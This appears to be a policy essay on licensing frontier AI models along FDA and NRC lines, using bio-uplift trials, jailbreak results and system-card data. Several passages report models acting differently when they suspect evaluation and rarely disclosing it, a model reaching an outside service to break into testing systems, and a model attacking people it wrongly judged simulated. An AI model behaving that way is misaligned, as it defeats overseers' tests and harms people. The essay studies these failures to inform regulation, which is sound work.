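*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is the closest thing to a drug trial in AI safety. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to either AI models from mid-2025 or ordinary internet access. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used independent adjudicators. About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

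This was a well-controlled investigation in the drug-law sense, and much better evidence than asking participants whether a model had helped them. Some of the biology figures for Mythos 5.2 come from asking participants. For example, 13 of 16 people said they could not have finished without the model, but this is only their opinion of what would have happened, and the FDA stopped accepting similar opinions from doctors after 1962.

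But the novice trial did not show that the models were harmless. So few people finished in either group that the result is consistent with AI raising the completion rate by about 6 percentage points, which would nearly double it. Researchers would need about 580 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent. The models tested were also more than a year older than Mythos 5.2.

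This affects how Congress should write the clause. Small trials often miss real effects, so a small trial usually hurts a drug company, which has to show that its drug has an effect. A small trial would help an AI developer that had to show only no significant increase in danger. The clause therefore requires the developer to prove that its safeguards work, so that a weak trial counts against the developer.

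Anthropic is unusually well placed to run such a trial because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. It could randomly assign skilled testers to one or the other, have them seek help with dangerous tasks, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. If 12 of 20 testers got dangerous help from Mythos and 1 of 20 got it from Fable, the difference would be far too large to attribute to luck, and the agency could check it from the transcripts.

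Even so, Fable would fail the clause as written, because the clause requires safeguards that "prevent" misuse and one tester got past Fable's safeguards. Real models would probably fail too. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, said that the institute's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. But the safeguards were improving. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting around a model's safety rules) had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

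If Congress replaced "prevent" with "make substantially harder", Fable would probably pass, but the public might still be in danger. Average results matter less for safeguards than for drugs because attackers learn from one another. A drug that fails in 5 percent of patients still helps the rest, but if one tester in 20 finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the other 19 can use it.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues tried to address this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). In their hypothetical case, a developer measures how much effort testers need to evade the safeguards, then uses a model of attackers' behavior to estimate how many would give up. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release. This is better than a simple pass rate, but the agency could check the effort measurements much more easily than the assumptions about how persistent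 terrorists are.

Pogorelec reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company considered the safeguards just as robust. Both could be true if Anthropic had removed only false alarms. Under this clause, it would have to show that the safeguards were as robust by putting the same harmful requests to both versions and comparing how many got through. Mythos is harder to fit into the clause because its main safeguard is the choice of customers, which the agency could audit but would find difficult to test in a controlled trial.

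### Benefits against catastrophic risks

Outsiders could confirm some of Mythos 5.2's benefits. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that it found roughly twice as many vulnerabilities as Mythos 5.1 in comparable searches of the Firefox browser. Anthropic also reported that the model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

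The agency would find the risk much harder to check, but it could still calculate how high the risk would have to be to cancel the benefits. Suppose the model is worth $2 billion a year more to its users than Opus 5.5, and the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $1 trillion. The benefits would outweigh the risk unless the annual chance of catastrophe exceeded 1 in 500.

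Almost nobody who reviewed Mythos 5.2 would put the added risk that high, so Anthropic would win. But a standard that allows a 1 in 500 chance each year of 100,000 deaths is very lax. The NRC's benchmark for a large radioactive release is 1 in a million per reactor per year. Congress could fix this by adding to the weighing an upper limit on risk that no amount of convenience for users could justify exceeding.

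The comparison with Opus 5.5 resembles a drug reviewer's comparison of a new drug with current treatments. It matters because most of the benefits of advanced AI were already available before Mythos 5.2. If the agency credited Mythos 5.2 with everything users did with it, the agency would count benefits that an older model could have provided.

The clause works best where it distinguishes between uses. Fable and Mythos are in effect one product with two labels, and the agency could approve Mythos for finding bugs in a company's own software but refuse it for work on dangerous pathogens. Anthropic already makes distinctions of this kind. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. The agency might have approved that change,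 because false alarms hinder legitimate researchers, but it would first have wanted evidence of both the benefits and the risks.

### Passing objective tests

The vehicle clause gives the clearest result. Mythos 5.2 took forbidden actions in 3.1 percent of the sandbox scenarios, so it would fail a test with a limit of 1 percent and pass one with a limit of 5 percent. The agency could check the result by running the test itself.

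That clarity depends on the agency choosing a sensible limit, and the sandbox result gives little help in choosing one. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, so the 3.1 percent rate doesn't predict how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The difference from Opus 5.5's 3.3 percent could easily be noise. If Anthropic had used 1,000 independent scenarios, for instance, the true rate for Mythos 5.2 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 4 percent.

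Precise limits can also lead to disputes about measurement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and the Opus 5.5 card said internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development. A few days before the Mythos 5.2 release, the evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic concluded that the new model had not crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz objected. A limit of two is not very useful if competing estimates fall on both sides of it.

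Another problem is that a model, unlike a crash dummy, can suspect that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, the agency can get the same result every time it repeats the test and still learn little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

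The error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs when it suspects a test and once in 10 when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of the agency's runs, the agency will measure a failure rate of about 0.5 percent (0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.1), well under the limit. If it suspects a test in only 5 percent of runs in ordinary use, the real rate will be about 9.5 percent.

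Nobody has published figures that would let the agency do this calculation for Mythos 5.2. Suspecting a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for cases in which it did. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, the suspicion appeared to influence a concrete choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

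The agency could not rely on models to disclose when they suspected they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, reports that AISI found the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warned that the problem becomes harder to detect as models become more capable.

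One possible remedy is to check the tests themselves. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple statistical tools called probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an openly available model. The probes could distinguish test prompts from prompts from real use. An agency could calibrate its tests the same way, discarding any that a probe easily distinguished from real use. This would resemble NHTSA's calibration of the crash dummy's neck, although a test that passed with one model might need recalibrating for the next.

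Bad test results remain informative even when good ones do not. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the AISI incident and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat such behavior as important evidence even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation. An agency could likewise treat a failed test as grounds for refusing release and a passed test as only one part of the case for it.

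Models can also cheat on tests. In one misconfigured AISI test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI cautioned that its monitor might miss some cheating, so its counts are minimums. A certificate based on the final score would be worthless if the model had cheated to get that score, so the agency would need the full transcripts.

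### No unreasonable risk, and the safety case

Under the last clause, Anthropic would not have to file anything, and the government would have to prove a violation, probably after something had gone wrong. On the evidence from November, the government would probably lose. Anthropic had tested the model, restricted the more dangerous version, and cut sandbox violations from 39 percent to 3.1 percent since Mythos 5. The government could argue that the company had loosened Fable's blocks and knew that test awareness made its results less reliable, but that case would be weak unless the government could name a cheap precaution the company had failed to take.

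Avoidability would matter more in a case about the break-ins. All four incidents that Anthropic found came from tests run by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Checking the connection before each test would have taken very little effort. A court could find the failure to check unreasonable without deciding how dangerous the model was in general.

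A safety case would give the government something to examine before release. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen, describes four kinds of argument for AI. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it can be trusted even though it is capable of causing one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

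Anthropic could use the incapability argument for novel biological weapons, where the model's poor judgment still limited it. It could not use that argument for cyberattacks, so it would have to rely on Fable's classifiers and its vetting of Mythos customers. It would be hard to argue that the model can be trusted so soon after the Mythos 5 incident, especially since the new model usually considered that it might be being tested.

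Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already resembles a safety case. It breaks the argument about misalignment into numbered claims, such as "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and supports them with narrower claims. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

This makes the reasoning easier to criticize, but "very unlikely" could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000. The supporting claims also partly depend on one another. If the company's tests missed a problem in earlier models, its experience with those models is weaker evidence about the new one. A reviewer could check whether each claim has support, but would need judgment to decide whether the whole argument is strong enough.

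### Proposals to license AI, and the objections

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Like the NRC, it would have examined the company as well as the product, including the company's systems for managing risk and reporting incidents. Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing more cautiously in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), as one way to enforce standards that experts still had to develop.

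In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, concluded that simply copying the drug model would suit AI badly. The product is hard to define when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third puts it into an application. The harms are also deeply uncertain and can spread far beyond the user. Carpenter and Ezell thought better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could reduce some of these problems.

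Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that safety depends on how a model is used. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the recipient is a customer or the target of a fraud, so testing the model alone can't establish whether the email is safe. This is a good objection to licensing a model as safe for every use, but a weaker one to a license limited to catastrophic risks, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask for help enhancing a dangerous pathogen. The distinction between Fable and Mythos also shows that a developer can set different conditions for different users.

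The same authors argued in another 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. The incidents of 2026 have begun to provide a history of smaller failures, which engineers can study as they do near misses in aviation. But these incidents are still little help in estimating how often a model would contribute to mass deaths. Regulators licensed the first commercial reactors without a failure history either, but they could calculate some of the dangers from physics and rely on physical barriers.

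The hardest objection to answer is that regulators would have no stable product to review. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) is dated September 1. Opus 5.5 followed on September 22 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so the company documented three major releases in ten weeks. An AI agency with the FDA's 180-day deadline could still be reviewing one model after its developer had replaced it twice.

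The agency could save time by reviewing only the differences between versions, as Anthropic already does in parts of its system cards. But that brings back the danger of drift, so the agency would also need to do a full review, perhaps once a year or after any large jump in test scores. Licensing the developer's methods for testing and securing its models would further reduce the number of separate reviews.

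Narayanan and Kapoor also objected in 2023 that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and would not stop others as training became cheaper. Both objections have merit. Limiting the license to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but it would not cover cheaper models as they caught up.

### Two tiers, and models already released

A reactor-style clause with two tiers could deal with precautions that are worth taking even when a model is already adequately safe:

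*A developer must take every measure the agency finds necessary for adequate protection against catastrophic harm, whatever it costs, and any further measure that reduces the risk by enough to justify its cost.*

Under this clause, the agency could require Fable to refuse help making a pathogen regardless of how many customers Anthropic would lose. Restoring some of the blocks that Anthropic removed in version 5.2 would more likely belong in the second tier. Suppose restoring them would cost legitimate users $50 million a year in lost work and reduce the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. The expected benefit would be $10 million a year, so the agency could not require it. If the reduction were 1 in 10,000, the benefit would be $100 million a year and Anthropic would have to restore the blocks.

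No available test can distinguish between those two probabilities. The second tier would therefore work best for precautions with obvious benefits and low costs, such as checking that a test environment is disconnected from the internet. For expensive precautions, the agency would often have to rely on judgment, as the NRC did when it required stronger vents after Fukushima even though the calculated costs exceeded the benefits.

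Models already on the market need their own rule:

*The agency may order a change to a released model, its safeguards or its terms of access if the model no longer provides adequate protection, or if the change would substantially reduce catastrophic risk at a justified cost.*

A backfit clause would be easier to apply to AI than to reactors in one respect. A utility may have to shut down a plant for months to install new equipment, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change a classifier within hours. It can also cut off access quickly. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software company Bike4Mind, records that users lost access to both models on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. A backfit clause would tie such an order to a published safety finding.

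The NRC's rule is also a poor model because it mainly limits the tightening of requirements, while AI developers often loosen safeguards themselves. If Fable 5.1 blocked about as many biology requests as Fable 5 did after the August change, the two reductions together would have left 9 percent of the original blocks (0.15 × 0.60). Most of the removed blocks may have been false alarms, but before making a cut that large, a developer should have to show the agency that dangerous requests would still be stopped.

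Neither part of the backfit clause would help much after a developer had published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers could keep running the old version and remove its safeguards. For such a model, the agency would have to decide before release and assume that every safeguard inside the model would eventually fail.
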